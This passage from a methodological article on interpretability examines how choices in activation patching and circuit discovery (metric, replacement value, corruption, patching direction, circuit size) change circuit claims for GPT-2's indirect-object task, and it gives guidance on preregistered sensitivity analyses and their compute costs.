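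The software was AutoCircuit, the library that Miller and colleagues released with their study of faithfulness metrics. Each specification went through three steps:

1. The software ranked the model's 32,491 edges by their estimated effect.
2. A threshold rule used the chosen metric to select a circuit size, from 10 to 10,000 edges. If no size met the threshold, the specification produced no circuit.
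3. A fixed program turned the circuit into a claim. It recorded whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed.

One of the seven ranking objectives crashed every time, which left six. Two of the seven replacement values, zeros and the mean over clean prompts, don't use the corrupted prompts. The other five can each be paired with four kinds of corruption, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations rather than 28. With two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts, this gives 6 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,320 rankings. Four metrics and three thresholds then give 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of them (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a claim.

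Mahale measures disagreement by the flip rate, the probability that two different specifications lead to different claims:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n_c*(*n_c* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the number of specifications and *n_c* is the number that lead to claim *c*. If four specifications give the claims A, A, B and C, one of the six pairs agrees, so the flip rate *F* is 5/6. With nine possible claims, as in this study, the flip rate can't go much above 89%, however unstable the results are.

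The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%. The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77% with different boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed, but fell to 57.3% when the claims didn't mention size.

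Mahale then calculated the flip rate among specifications that share one setting:

| Choice held fixed | Options | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Replacement value | 7 | 70.1% |
| Ranking objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

No single choice accounts for most of the disagreement. Agreeing on the metric helps most, but still leaves different claims in 59.4% of pairs.

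Interactions show up more clearly in circuit size. In Mahale's analysis, the combination of replacement value and corrupted prompts accounts for 78.8% of the variation in the logarithm of circuit size, while the replacement value alone accounts for only 4.4%. The 78.8% may include the corruption's own effect as well as the interaction, because the design applies the corruptions only within certain replacements. The preprint doesn't give the flip rate with both choices fixed, which would show how much of the disagreement they cause together.

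### How circuit size distorts the comparison

Two circuits of very different sizes always have a low Jaccard index, even when one contains the other. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their index is only 0.001. Many pairs in the study differ this much in size, because 2,492 of the 7,561 circuits have 10 edges and 2,067 have 10,000.

The circuits' sizes alone nearly determine the median overlap. Circuits of these sizes would agree as closely as possible if every smaller circuit were part of every larger one and circuits of the same size were identical. Even then, the median overlap would be only 5%, compared with the 4% that Mahale found. The mean is more informative. It was 14%, compared with 29% under perfect nesting. The circuits do disagree about edges, but far less than a median of 4% suggests.

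Circuit size also helps explain the two most common claims, which attribute the behaviour to early and late layers respectively. Mahale says that they contradict each other, but both could be true. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges give the same claim, which, judging by the counts, can only be "early layers, distributed". These circuits account for 2,692 of the 3,107 specifications that give that claim. A small circuit of late heads could be part of such a large circuit, so the strongest edges could be late even if most edges of the large circuit are early.

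Circuit size affects the flip rate enough to reverse the comparison between discovered and random circuits. Mahale drew random sets of edges with the same sizes as the discovered circuits and ran them through the same program. Over all pairs, the random circuits had a lower flip rate (67.7%), so the discovered circuits looked less stable. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more stable, flipping in 27.5% of pairs compared with 42.3% for the random ones.

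A simplified case shows how this can happen. Half of the circuits are small, half are large, and the only possible claims are "early" and "late". Large circuits always give "early". Small discovered circuits always give "late", while small random circuits give each claim half the time.

| | Discovered | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, both circuits small | 0% | 50% |
| Flip rate, both circuits large | 0% | 0% |
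| Flip rate, one small and one large | 100% | 50% |
| Flip rate, equal sizes | 0% | 25% |
| Flip rate, all pairs | 50% | 37.5% |

The discovered circuits are perfectly consistent at each size but look less consistent overall, because the claim they support changes with size. In the real data, 79% of pairs combine circuits of different sizes. The published rates imply that the claims differ in about 85% of those pairs for discovered circuits and 74% for random ones.

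Circuit size also distorts the figure of 27.5%. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges never flip, and they make up about 40% of the equal-sized pairs. Without them, the flip rate is about 45% for discovered circuits and 70% for random ones. The advantage over chance comes from circuits of up to 200 edges. At 500 edges or more, random sets touch nearly every component and lead to almost the same claim, so they are no longer a useful baseline.

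Even when size is held fixed and left out of the claim, the main layer band differs in 27.1% of pairs. This is the study's best evidence that reasonable choices can change where the behaviour seems to happen.

### Could the different circuits share one mechanism?

Circuits with different edges may still do the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found for copying. Mahale calls this the strongest objection to the study and answers it by comparing which prompts each circuit gets right. Two circuits agreed, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, on 60.3% of prompts on average. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

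κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two circuits with the same accuracies would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015 over all pairs and between 0.016 and 0.047 at each circuit size, and concluded that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

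This answer doesn't hold for the smallest circuits, which get about 51% of prompts right, roughly what guessing between two names would give. Two circuits that guessed would agree on about half of the prompts, and these agreed on 52%. The low kappa shows that neither circuit does the task reliably, but it isn't evidence that they do it in different ways.

Accurate circuits pose a different problem, because their kappa depends entirely on whether a few mistakes coincide. The most accurate circuits in the range get about 95% of prompts right. Suppose two circuits each get 5 of 100 prompts wrong, with no mistakes in common. They agree on 90 prompts, but chance alone predicts 90.5, so kappa is slightly negative, even though the two could use the same mechanism for the 90 prompts they both get right.

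At intermediate accuracy, a low kappa would be better evidence, because two circuits with the same mechanism should tend to fail on the same difficult prompts. But kappa has to be computed with both circuits scored on the same prompts. The random seed in this study selects the prompts, and the preprint doesn't report whether circuits from different seeds were compared on a common set. If they were not, the circuits' mistakes would be unrelated by design. A transfer test like the one in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* would address the objection more directly.

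Mahale also claims that the descriptions vary more than the behaviour does. Mahale reports that, over all pairs, claims differ 33 percentage points more often than right-or-wrong verdicts, but that at fixed size this gap is below the preregistered minimum of 10 points at six of the ten sizes and negative at five of those six.

### What the metric axis combines

The four metrics are logit difference, KL divergence, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For the last two, Mahale cites *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), which defines them for explanations that highlight words in a text. Sufficiency compares the model's confidence on the highlighted words alone with its confidence on the full text. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses when those words are deleted. If a model is 70% sure that a film review is positive,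 and 40% sure without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

The preprint doesn't explain how it adapts these definitions to circuits. The natural adaptation is to measure sufficiency by overwriting everything outside the circuit, and comprehensiveness by overwriting the circuit itself. AutoCircuit has separate settings for patching the edges inside and outside a circuit. If Mahale used the two metrics this way, switching between them also changes which components are overwritten, which is a separate choice from how to score the output.

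The discard rates fit this interpretation:

| Metric | Specifications with a circuit | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 77.9% |

Damaging a model by removing a few important edges is much easier than reproducing its behaviour with those edges alone. A circuit would therefore plausibly pass a comprehensiveness test under almost every specification and fail a sufficiency test under most of them. Part of the apparent effect of the metric would then arise because some specifications test whether the circuit is necessary and others test whether it is sufficient.

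The uneven discarding also affects the table of remaining flip rates. Comprehensiveness was supposed to account for a quarter of the specifications, but it accounts for 52% of those that remained. Because the calculation counts pairs, its share of the pairs with a common metric is 77%. The 59.4% figure therefore mostly reflects disagreement under comprehensiveness, and the other three metrics could behave quite differently.

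In this design, the metric also does not affect how edges are ranked. It can change a claim only by changing which circuit size is selected or whether the specification produces a circuit at all. Its effect on claims is therefore hard to separate from the effects of circuit size and of discarding specifications that produce no circuit.

### How far the result extends

*Explanation Multiplicity* is a single-author preprint about one small model and one task. All its discovery methods estimate edge effects from gradients, as EAP does, so some of the disagreement may come from the estimates and might shrink with exact patching. Mahale also compared circuits found with different replacement values and corruptions. Changing these changes the question being tested, so the circuits may legitimately differ.

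The study's grid does not vary patching direction separately, although the AutoCircuit library could have supported this with its switch that exchanges the clean and corrupted prompts. The study therefore leaves out one of the choices that most strongly change which heads seem important in the IOI task.

Adding defensible options that the library lacks, such as optimal ablation, could lower or raise the measured flip rate. The rate would fall if most of the new options led to the most common claim, and rise if they led to other claims. The absence of these options therefore doesn't support Mahale's description of the measured rate as a lower bound for the field.

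Mahale's preprint describes a plan to repeat the experiment on Pythia-160M, with 924 discovery runs and success criteria fixed in advance. Mahale had not run it as of August 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early October.

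## What would count as a robust result?

A result is robust if the claim it supports holds under every reasonable specification that could have contradicted it. Those specifications depend on the claim. For example, if two specifications produce circuits that share few edges, they contradict a claim about which edges matter, but they may still support a claim that the circuit lies in the late layers. The specifications also have to agree more than they would by chance, and even then they could all share the same error.

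### Matching the measure to the claim

| Claim | Suitable measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Head 9.9 supports the answer "Mary" | sign and size of its effect, with a margin of error | the effect changes sign or could be zero |
| Head 9.9 is one of the ten most important heads | overlap between the top tens | the head drops out of the top ten |
| The heads have a stable order of importance | rank correlation | the order changes |
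| Late layers do most of the work | each layer's share of the total effect | early layers have the largest share |
| These 40 edges form the circuit | Jaccard index, and how often each edge appears | other edges take their place |
| The model copies the name | agreement between predicted and actual answers, corrected for chance | the answer doesn't follow the copied name |

In the IOI comparison, head 9.9 had a positive effect in both patching directions, but the effect was about nine times as large under denoising. The claim that the head supports "Mary" is therefore robust to the choice of direction, but a claim about how much it contributes is not. Neither kind of claim is robust for head 9.6, because the sign of its effect changes with the direction.

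A claim about layers can hold even when every head changes. If one specification identifies heads 9.6 and 9.9 and another identifies 10.0 and 10.2, the Jaccard index of the two sets is zero, yet all four heads are in late layers. Adding up effects is safer than counting edges, since weak edges can outnumber strong ones.

Measures of overlap compare locations, not computations, so they can't test whether the model copies the name. A better test is to patch in a name mover's output from a sentence whose answer is "Alice". If the head copies names, the model should now favour "Alice". The experimenter can compare this prediction with the model's output on each prompt and correct for chance with Cohen's kappa. The correction matters when one answer is common. If the model answers "Mary" on 90% of prompts, always predicting "Mary" is right 90% of the time but gives a kappa of zero.

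Rank correlation and top-ten overlap can also disagree. Suppose two specifications rank the 144 heads of GPT-2 small identically, except that the top ten heads in each ranking are 11th to 20th in the other. The rank correlation is 0.996, although the top tens have no head in common. If the top tens are instead identical and the other 134 heads are in random order, the correlation averages only 0.19. Exploratory patching usually aims to find the strongest components, so top-ten overlap is the better measure for it. Two random sets of ten heads would share 0.7 heads on average.

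### Which options are interchangeable

A disagreement between specifications is a problem only if both were reasonable ways to test the same claim. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue that researchers often treat options as interchangeable without checking. They recommend first checking that the options are equally valid and estimate the same effect with comparable precision, which are also the three conditions set in the *SMART App*. Their advice depends on what the researcher knows about the options.

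| Judgement | What to do | Example from patching |
|---|---|---|
| The options are equivalent (Type E) | put them in one multiverse | two sets of unrelated names in the corrupted prompt |
| One option is better, or they test different things (Type N) | keep the better one, or analyse them separately | probability and logit difference, when looking for negative heads |
| Nobody knows (Type U) | analyse them separately and treat the results as exploratory | zeros and an optimal constant, when the role of constant information is unclear |

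Del Giudice and Gangestad use simulated data to show what can go wrong. In their data on 300 people, inflammation has a true direct effect of 0.20 on depression. They first combined every option they could think of: 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers. Across the 1,216 specifications, the median estimate was 0.01. Only 27% of the estimates were statistically significant, and these were split between positive and negative effects. A reader would probably conclude that inflammation has no effect.

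One cause was controlling for fatigue, which the simulation made an effect of both inflammation and depression. Controlling for a shared effect distorts the relation between its causes, and the specifications that did so tended to give negative estimates. Del Giudice and Gangestad removed about 99% of the original grid by keeping only justified options, which left two sets of six specifications, one set for each plausible assumption about fatigue.

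The share of good specifications falls quickly as choices multiply. With five choices of two options each, if each choice has one better option, only 1 of the 32 specifications uses all the better options, so most of the grid can be wrong.

Removing options also lets the experimenter remove unwelcome results. Del Giudice and Gangestad avoid this by judging a measure on evidence other than the result in dispute. They doubted one of their four markers of inflammation because it hardly correlated with the other three, not because of its relation to depression. In patching, an experimenter can legitimately doubt Gaussian noise because restoring the S-inhibition heads fails to repair a noisy run, but not because an expected peak disappears.

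### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two specifications can disagree because one is defective, because they address different questions, or because the estimates are noisy. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports extreme scores caused by tiny denominators (a defect), templates with separate circuits (different questions), and edge scores that vary less with a better estimator (noise).

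A specification is defective if it fails on cases where the answer is known. Copying the whole residual stream at every position from one run into another should reproduce the first run's output exactly. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the code. The corrupted prompt should also remove the behaviour, and the metric should be able to detect an effect of the expected sign. These checks take little compute, so it makes sense to run them first.

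**Different questions** produce results that differ in ways the experimenter can predict. Before comparing the results, the experimenter writes down what information each specification removes and which components should therefore change. In the X-Proportion model, for instance, the experimenter can use this list to predict exactly which connection differs between the two circuits. Such a difference should persist as the number of prompts grows.

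Noise should shrink with more data. Quadrupling the number of independent prompts halves the standard error of an average effect. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) tested this on vision transformers, which process images instead of text, and found that circuits from repeated runs became steadily more alike as the number of images increased. Running the same specification twice on fresh prompts is also useful. If those two runs differ as much as runs of different specifications do, noise is enough to explain the difference between specifications.

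However, more data doesn't remove a systematic error. If a gradient-based method such as EAP consistently overestimates an edge's effect, for example, using 10,000 prompts instead of 100 will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be too high. Comparing the estimate with the effect measured by exactly patching that edge would reveal the error.

### A minimum overlap of 0.8

Researchers have proposed two numerical criteria for robustness, the first of which applies to circuits. In their study of statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They offer this tentatively and want the field to discuss the threshold. Most of the circuits they tested fall below it.

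Two circuits of 100 edges must share at least 89 edges to reach an index of 0.8, because they then have 111 distinct edges between them and 89/111 = 0.80. In a circuit of eight edges, replacing one lowers the index to 7/9 = 0.78. Very large circuits can reach 0.8 by chance, because two random sets that each contain 90% of a model's edges have an expected index of about 0.82.

The average overlap also doesn't show how the circuits disagree. Suppose the resamples produce two circuits equally often, and these overlap by 0.6. About half of all pairs are identical, so the mean is about 0.8, although no pair has that overlap. Méloux and colleagues saw several peaks in the distribution of overlaps for GPT-2 small. They say they would expect this if distinct circuits fit equally well, but that a few borderline edges could also cause it.

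Counting how often each edge appears is more informative. If ten edges appear in every circuit and ten others are different each time, any two circuits share 10 of their 30 distinct edges and have an index of 0.33. The circuit as a whole is not robust, but the claim about the ten recurring edges is well supported. *Seeing Through Circuits* classifies an edge as stable if it appears in more than 90% of repeated runs, borderline from 50% to 90%, and unstable below that.

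*Certified Circuits* (2026) turns such frequencies into a guarantee. The method runs a discovery algorithm on many copies of a dataset, each with some examples deleted at random, and records how often each component is included. It then certifies the component as in or out of the circuit, or abstains if the frequency is not decisive. A theorem guarantees that a certified decision stays the same if a limited number of examples are added, removed or replaced. The guarantee doesn't extend to other metrics or replacement values, and it doesn't show that the discovery algorithm was right about the component.

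### A minimum share for the commonest claim

The second criterion applies to claims. Mahale proposes that a claim is fit to file with a regulator if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the modal share, the fraction of specifications that support the commonest claim, and α is the tolerated fraction that may support something else. Mahale set tolerances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in advance, and the IOI circuits failed all three.

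Suppose 12 specifications say where a behaviour takes place: 9 give "late layers", 2 give "early" and 1 gives "middle". The modal share is 9/12 = 0.75. The pairwise disagreement (Mahale's flip rate) is

1 − (9 × 8 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (12 × 11) = 1 − 74/132 = 0.44

At α = 0.2 the criterion requires a share of 0.80, so the claim "late layers" fails.

The verdict can change without new evidence. For example, an experimenter might repeat three of the "late" specifications using the difference in log-probabilities instead of the difference in logits. The two metrics are always equal, so the three new specifications must also give "late".

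| Specifications | Late | Early | Middle | Modal share | Pairwise disagreement | Verdict at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 12 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | fails |
| Three duplicates of "late" added | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.36 | passes |
| Three duplicates of "early" added | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | fails |

Exact duplicate specifications are easy to remove, but near-duplicates, such as three specifications whose noise strengths differ by 1%, are harder to handle. One solution is to group similar specifications and give each group the same total weight. The grouping is a judgement, so the experimenter should choose the groups before seeing the results.

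A vague claim can also pass more easily. With only two possible values, the modal share cannot fall below 50%. Mahale's coarsest statement had two possible values and a modal share of 73%, while the main statement had nine and a modal share of 41%. A pass also leaves more disagreement than the tolerance suggests. When the modal share is exactly 80% in a large grid, two specifications chosen at random still disagree 32% to 36% of the time.

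### How much agreement chance would produce

Both criteria lack a baseline and need one. For example, Mahale's random sets of 1,000 or more edges would pass the modal share criterion at any tolerance, because they all led to the same claim and so have a modal share of 100%.

Two random sets of *k* edges from a model with *E* edges have a Jaccard index of about *k*/(2*E* − *k*). At Mahale's median size of 200 edges out of 32,491, this is 0.3%. The measured average of 14% is about 45 times as high, but Mahale points out that beating such a low baseline doesn't show much. It shows that a discovery method has found something, but not that it finds the same thing each time.

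The baseline must match the circuit in size, since larger sets of edges overlap more and usually perform better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit did better than all 100. The random sets did not have to form connected paths, so some may have performed badly only because they could not carry information from the input to the output. Random sets that match the circuit's number of edges in each layer and include an unbroken path through the model would be a harder test.

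Those sets would still not account for the search. An algorithm that tries millions of combinations may find a circuit that works on the test prompts even if the model doesn't normally use it. The matching baseline is to run the same search where there is no learned mechanism to find. Makelov and colleagues did this by giving an MLP layer random weights, and they still found an effective direction.

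### Errors that all specifications share

A modal share of 100% may only mean that every specification has the same limitation. Suppose an experimenter tests the IOI circuit with four metrics and three sets of corrupted prompts but uses only noising. Name mover 9.9 might look minor in all 12 specifications. Adding another noising specification would not help, but a single denoising run could overturn the conclusion.

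Agreement between different kinds of evidence supports a result more strongly than agreement between many similar specifications. For example, if exact patching, an attention head's attention pattern and its effect on new names all suggest that the head copies names, a single error is unlikely to explain all three.

### Many explanations can pass the same test

Results can also support the same explanation across specifications while supporting a different explanation equally well. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data could not determine it. Adding prompts can reduce sampling noise, but it can't distinguish between explanations that fit every prompt equally well.

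Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

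They searched in two ways:

- They ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.
- They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They required that changing those neurons always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 distinct matches, including some for each algorithm.

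As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts are high partly because XOR is so simple. It has only four possible inputs, so a circuit that answered at random would get all four right once in 16 tries. Some of the 85 circuits may also be smaller ones with harmless extra edges. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as gates were added, up to four, which suggests that more complex behaviour rules out more explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

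Whether this matters depends on the claim. Any explanation that reliably predicts or controls the network may be enough for someone who wants only to do that, but someone who claims to know which algorithm the network uses has to rule out the other explanations. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

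### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in a trained language model. They searched for sheaves, circuits that can do a task even when everything outside them is set to zero. Their algorithm switches edges on or off by gradient descent. It rewards correct answers and small circuits, and requires the edges outside the circuit to fail at the task. After finding one sheaf, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

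For IOI, one sheaf had 1,158 edges and another had 1,289. Both answered every prompt correctly, yet shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. On eight other sets of tasks, the overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%. Across 20 searches on IOI, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one sheaf, but only 11 appeared in every sheaf.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many valid circuits and no unique mechanism. In support, they prove that, under certain assumptions, there are so many possible sets of edges that different sets can add up to nearly the same output. The low overlap between the sheaves is convincing, but several of their results suggest that the sheaves are less independent than the overlap implies.

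They describe the overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, less than half of the observed 96. The shared edges also seem important. Removing the first sheaf from the model leaves 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, no better than guessing between two names. Either the second sheaf can't work without the 96 shared edges, or the other edges left in the model interfere with it. When Chen and colleagues kept only 11 edges that recurred across searches, the model still answered over 90% of prompts correctly.

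They then reduced these 11 edges to three, which lead from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. This sheaf reached 86.7% accuracy. But 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of "Mary" in the intact model. One plausible explanation is that the isolated head can no longer pick out a name and attends to all the words about equally. It would then lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" only once. If so, the sheaf gets the right answer by a shortcut that differs from the head's usual role. A circuit that works in isolation may not show how the full model does the task.

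Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using all three, it found no sheaf above 80% accuracy for IOI as a whole, but it did find accurate sheaves for ABBA and BABA sentences separately. Whether these edges are indispensable therefore depends on whether the claim covers one name order or both.

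A stricter target also made the circuits more alike. With another method, Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between IOI circuits from different random starts was 0.064 when the circuit only had to choose the right name. It rose to 0.340 when the circuit had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra agreement comes from edges that preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with the task. If they are right, the higher overlap supports claims about how GPT-2 produces its whole output, but not about how it chooses between "Mary" and "John".

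## How should a sensitivity analysis be run and reported?

Before seeing any results, the experimenter should write down the claim and the full list of specifications, and afterwards report the result of every specification, including the ones that failed. Mahale's IOI study did this. Other recent patching papers tend to repeat their analysis under one or two alternative choices and leave the rest fixed.

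### Seven studies, seven methods

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven well-known studies from 2020 to 2023 and found that each differed from all the others in at least one choice. The last column shows whether each study tested its circuit's ability to restore the behaviour in a corrupted run or to maintain it in a clean one.

| Subject of the study | Parts patched | Replacement | Token positions | Test |
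|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | heads and neurons | clean activation | all | restore |
| Factual recall | layers | clean activation | selected | restore |
| Docstring | heads | clean activation | selected in the search, all in the test | restore |
| IOI | heads in the test, paths in the search | mean | selected | maintain |
| Automated discovery (ACDC) | edges between heads and MLPs | corrupted activation | all | maintain |
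| Greater-than | paths through heads and MLPs | corrupted activation | all | maintain |
| Athletes' sports | paths through heads and MLPs | corrupted activation | selected | maintain |

The last two studies differ only in the token positions they patch, while the studies of factual recall and IOI have little in common. So if two published circuits have different scores, the difference may come from the tests rather than the circuits.

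In this classification, none of the seven studies uses either of the tests that can detect a missing backup, which are destroying performance and maintaining failure. (Wang and colleagues did find the backup name movers, but in a separate experiment.)

### What recent papers check

Three papers from 2026 include useful checks. *Temporal Preference Concepts* reports both patching directions, and *Weight Patching* repeats its ranking with a second metric. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds each circuit on three datasets, compares it with random circuits of the same size, and repeats its transfer test with zero and mean ablation. These examples don't show how common such checks are.

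*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (July 2026) is one of the more thorough papers. It looks for the circuit that lets a model continue "The bridge was inspected by the" with a person rather than a thing. The researchers repeated the search with three random seeds, each with its own sample of 500 prompt pairs. The circuits from different runs overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0, and circuits of the same size were equally faithful.

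The circuits were also tested on other sentences and other sets of answers. When both changed at once, the circuits' accuracy was only 5% to 52%, while the full models still reached 84% to 94%.

The three repeated searches test whether the circuit depends on the sample of prompts. They leave several other choices untested:

- **Template and selection.** All three samples use one sentence template. They also contain only pairs that the model got right by a clear margin, and each model got fewer than half of the pairs right. The overlap might be lower on harder sentences.
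- **Metric.** The researchers compared three metrics before the search and chose the average logit difference between nouns for people and nouns for things. That comparison shows how well each metric separates the two kinds of sentence, but not whether each would select the same edges.
- **Replacement value.** Every replacement activation comes from the paired prompt, so the searches don't show what a mean or an unrelated sentence would give.
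- **Estimator.** All three searches use EAP-IG, so any consistent error in its estimates would appear in all of them.

The paper tests whole circuits in both patching directions, but uses the same ranking of edges for both. It acknowledges in its limitations section that using another metric, contrast or intervention might identify a different structure.

### Decisions to make before the first run

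Suppose an experimenter suspects that a head, H, supports the answer "Mary" in IOI sentences. The plan would have five parts.

1. **State the claim so that a result could contradict it.** For example, patching H alone moves the model towards "Mary" by at least 5% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A specification supports the claim if the whole 95% interval lies above 5%, contradicts it if the whole interval lies below, and is otherwise unclear.
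2. **Name a primary specification and justify it.** The experimenter might choose denoising because the claim is that H carries the answer, prompts with swapped roles because they give the model a clear opposite answer, and logit difference because it compares the two names directly. Naming this specification in advance prevents the experimenter from later presenting the most favourable result as the main one.
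3. **List the alternatives and explain why each tests the same claim.** Here they could be noising, two other corruptions and probability as a second metric. An option that changes the question belongs in a separate analysis.
4. **Set rules for discarding a specification.** For instance, the experimenter could discard a corruption if the model still prefers "Mary" on more than a quarter of the corrupted prompts.
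5. **Choose fresh prompts.** If the experimenter picked H because it had the largest effect in an earlier sweep, that effect is probably too high. The largest of 156 noisy estimates tends to be one with an error in its favour. New prompts remove this bias.

Mahale shows how to avoid quietly changing such a plan to fit the results. He saved it with a timestamp before the main run and drafted one abstract for each possible outcome. He also logged every later change with its date and noted whether he had made it before or after seeing the result it affected. A small trial run had shown that his threshold rule would discard far more specifications under some metrics than others, so he could disclose this before he finalized the plan.

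### The cost in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, or 156 components. If the experimenter patches each one at all token positions, with 100 prompt pairs, three corruptions and both patching directions, the total is

156 × 100 × 3 × 2 = 93,600 patched runs.

The experimenter also needs 400 ordinary runs to store activations, 100 on clean prompts and 300 on corrupted ones. With 100 prompts in a batch, the patched runs take 936 batches. The table shows how much extra compute some additions would take.

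| Addition | Extra patched runs |
|---|---|
| Another metric | 0 |
| Bootstrap of the stored effects | 0 |
| Mean ablation on the clean prompts | 15,600 |
| A fourth corruption, in both directions | 31,200 |
| A second set of 100 prompt pairs | 93,600 |
| Each of 15 token positions separately | about 1.3 million |
| All 32,491 edges instead of the 156 components | about 19.4 million |

Experimenters can add another metric without rerunning the experiment only if they have saved the outputs it requires. Logit difference requires two numbers from each run, but KL divergence requires the logits of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. At two bytes each, these would take up about 9.4 gigabytes for the whole grid. It is usually easier to compute every metric during the run. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this takes little compute compared with the run itself.

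### Bootstrapping the stored effects

The experimenter should save the effect of every patch on every prompt pair, not just the averages. They can then resample the prompt pairs with replacement perhaps 1,000 times, average each patch's effect in each resample, and use the middle 95% of those averages as a confidence interval. If the prompts come from a few templates, it is better to resample whole templates, because prompts with the same template may behave alike.

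Each draw should use the same prompts for every specification, so that the experimenter can also compute an interval for the difference between two specifications. Two effects can have overlapping intervals and still differ reliably, for example if one is slightly larger than the other on nearly every prompt.

Bootstrapping a circuit takes more compute. If the experimenter has saved each edge's score on each prompt, choosing a new circuit for every resample needs no further runs, but testing those circuits does. With 100 resamples and 100 prompts, the tests take 10,000 runs per specification. A search such as ACDC also has to start again for every resample, because whether it removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed.

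These intervals cover only the choice of prompts. For a statistic computed across the whole grid, such as the share of specifications that support a claim, Mahale resamples the specifications instead. He doesn't compute *p*-values across them, because they are a designed list rather than a random sample.

### What to cut for a larger model

A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,200 heads and MLP layers. The same grid would need 3.12 million patched runs, and each run would cost far more than in GPT-2 small. The experimenter can save most of them by working in two stages:

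- Patch every component on 20 prompt pairs, with one corruption but in both directions. This takes 208,000 runs.
- Take the 50 components with the largest effects in either direction and 50 others at random, and run the full grid on these 100 with new prompts. This takes 60,000 runs.

The total is 268,000 runs, less than a tenth of the full grid. The random components show whether the first stage missed anything important. Patching in only one direction in the first stage would be a poor way to reduce the number of runs, since in the IOI circuit it would miss either the name movers or most of the heads that steer them. It is better to use fewer prompts, or to start with whole layers and split only the important ones into heads.

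Gradient approximations such as EAP save much more compute because they estimate the effects of all edges from a few passes through the model, but they also add error. EAP assumes that the metric keeps changing at the rate given by the gradient, so its error tends to grow with the size of the change in activation. Estimates may therefore be less accurate for corruptions that change the activations more, and two corruptions could seem to disagree only because of the approximation. The experimenter can check this by exactly patching the highest-ranked edges and a random sample of the rest under each specification, and reporting how closely the estimates match the exact effects.

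Other shortcuts are worth checking in the same way. *reward-lens* compares patching with a simpler calculation, the direct contribution of each attention or MLP layer to the final score of a reward model (a model that rates other models' answers). The average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in another, so direct contributions did not predict which layers mattered when patched.

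### A model table

The table below shows the plan for head H. **All the numbers are invented.** Effects are shares of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and a positive effect means H supports "Mary".

| No. | Corrupted prompts | Direction | Metric | Effect | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (primary) | roles swapped | denoising | logit difference | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.25 | supports |
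| 2 | roles swapped | denoising | probability | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.12 | supports |
| 3 | roles swapped | noising | logit difference | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.23 | supports |
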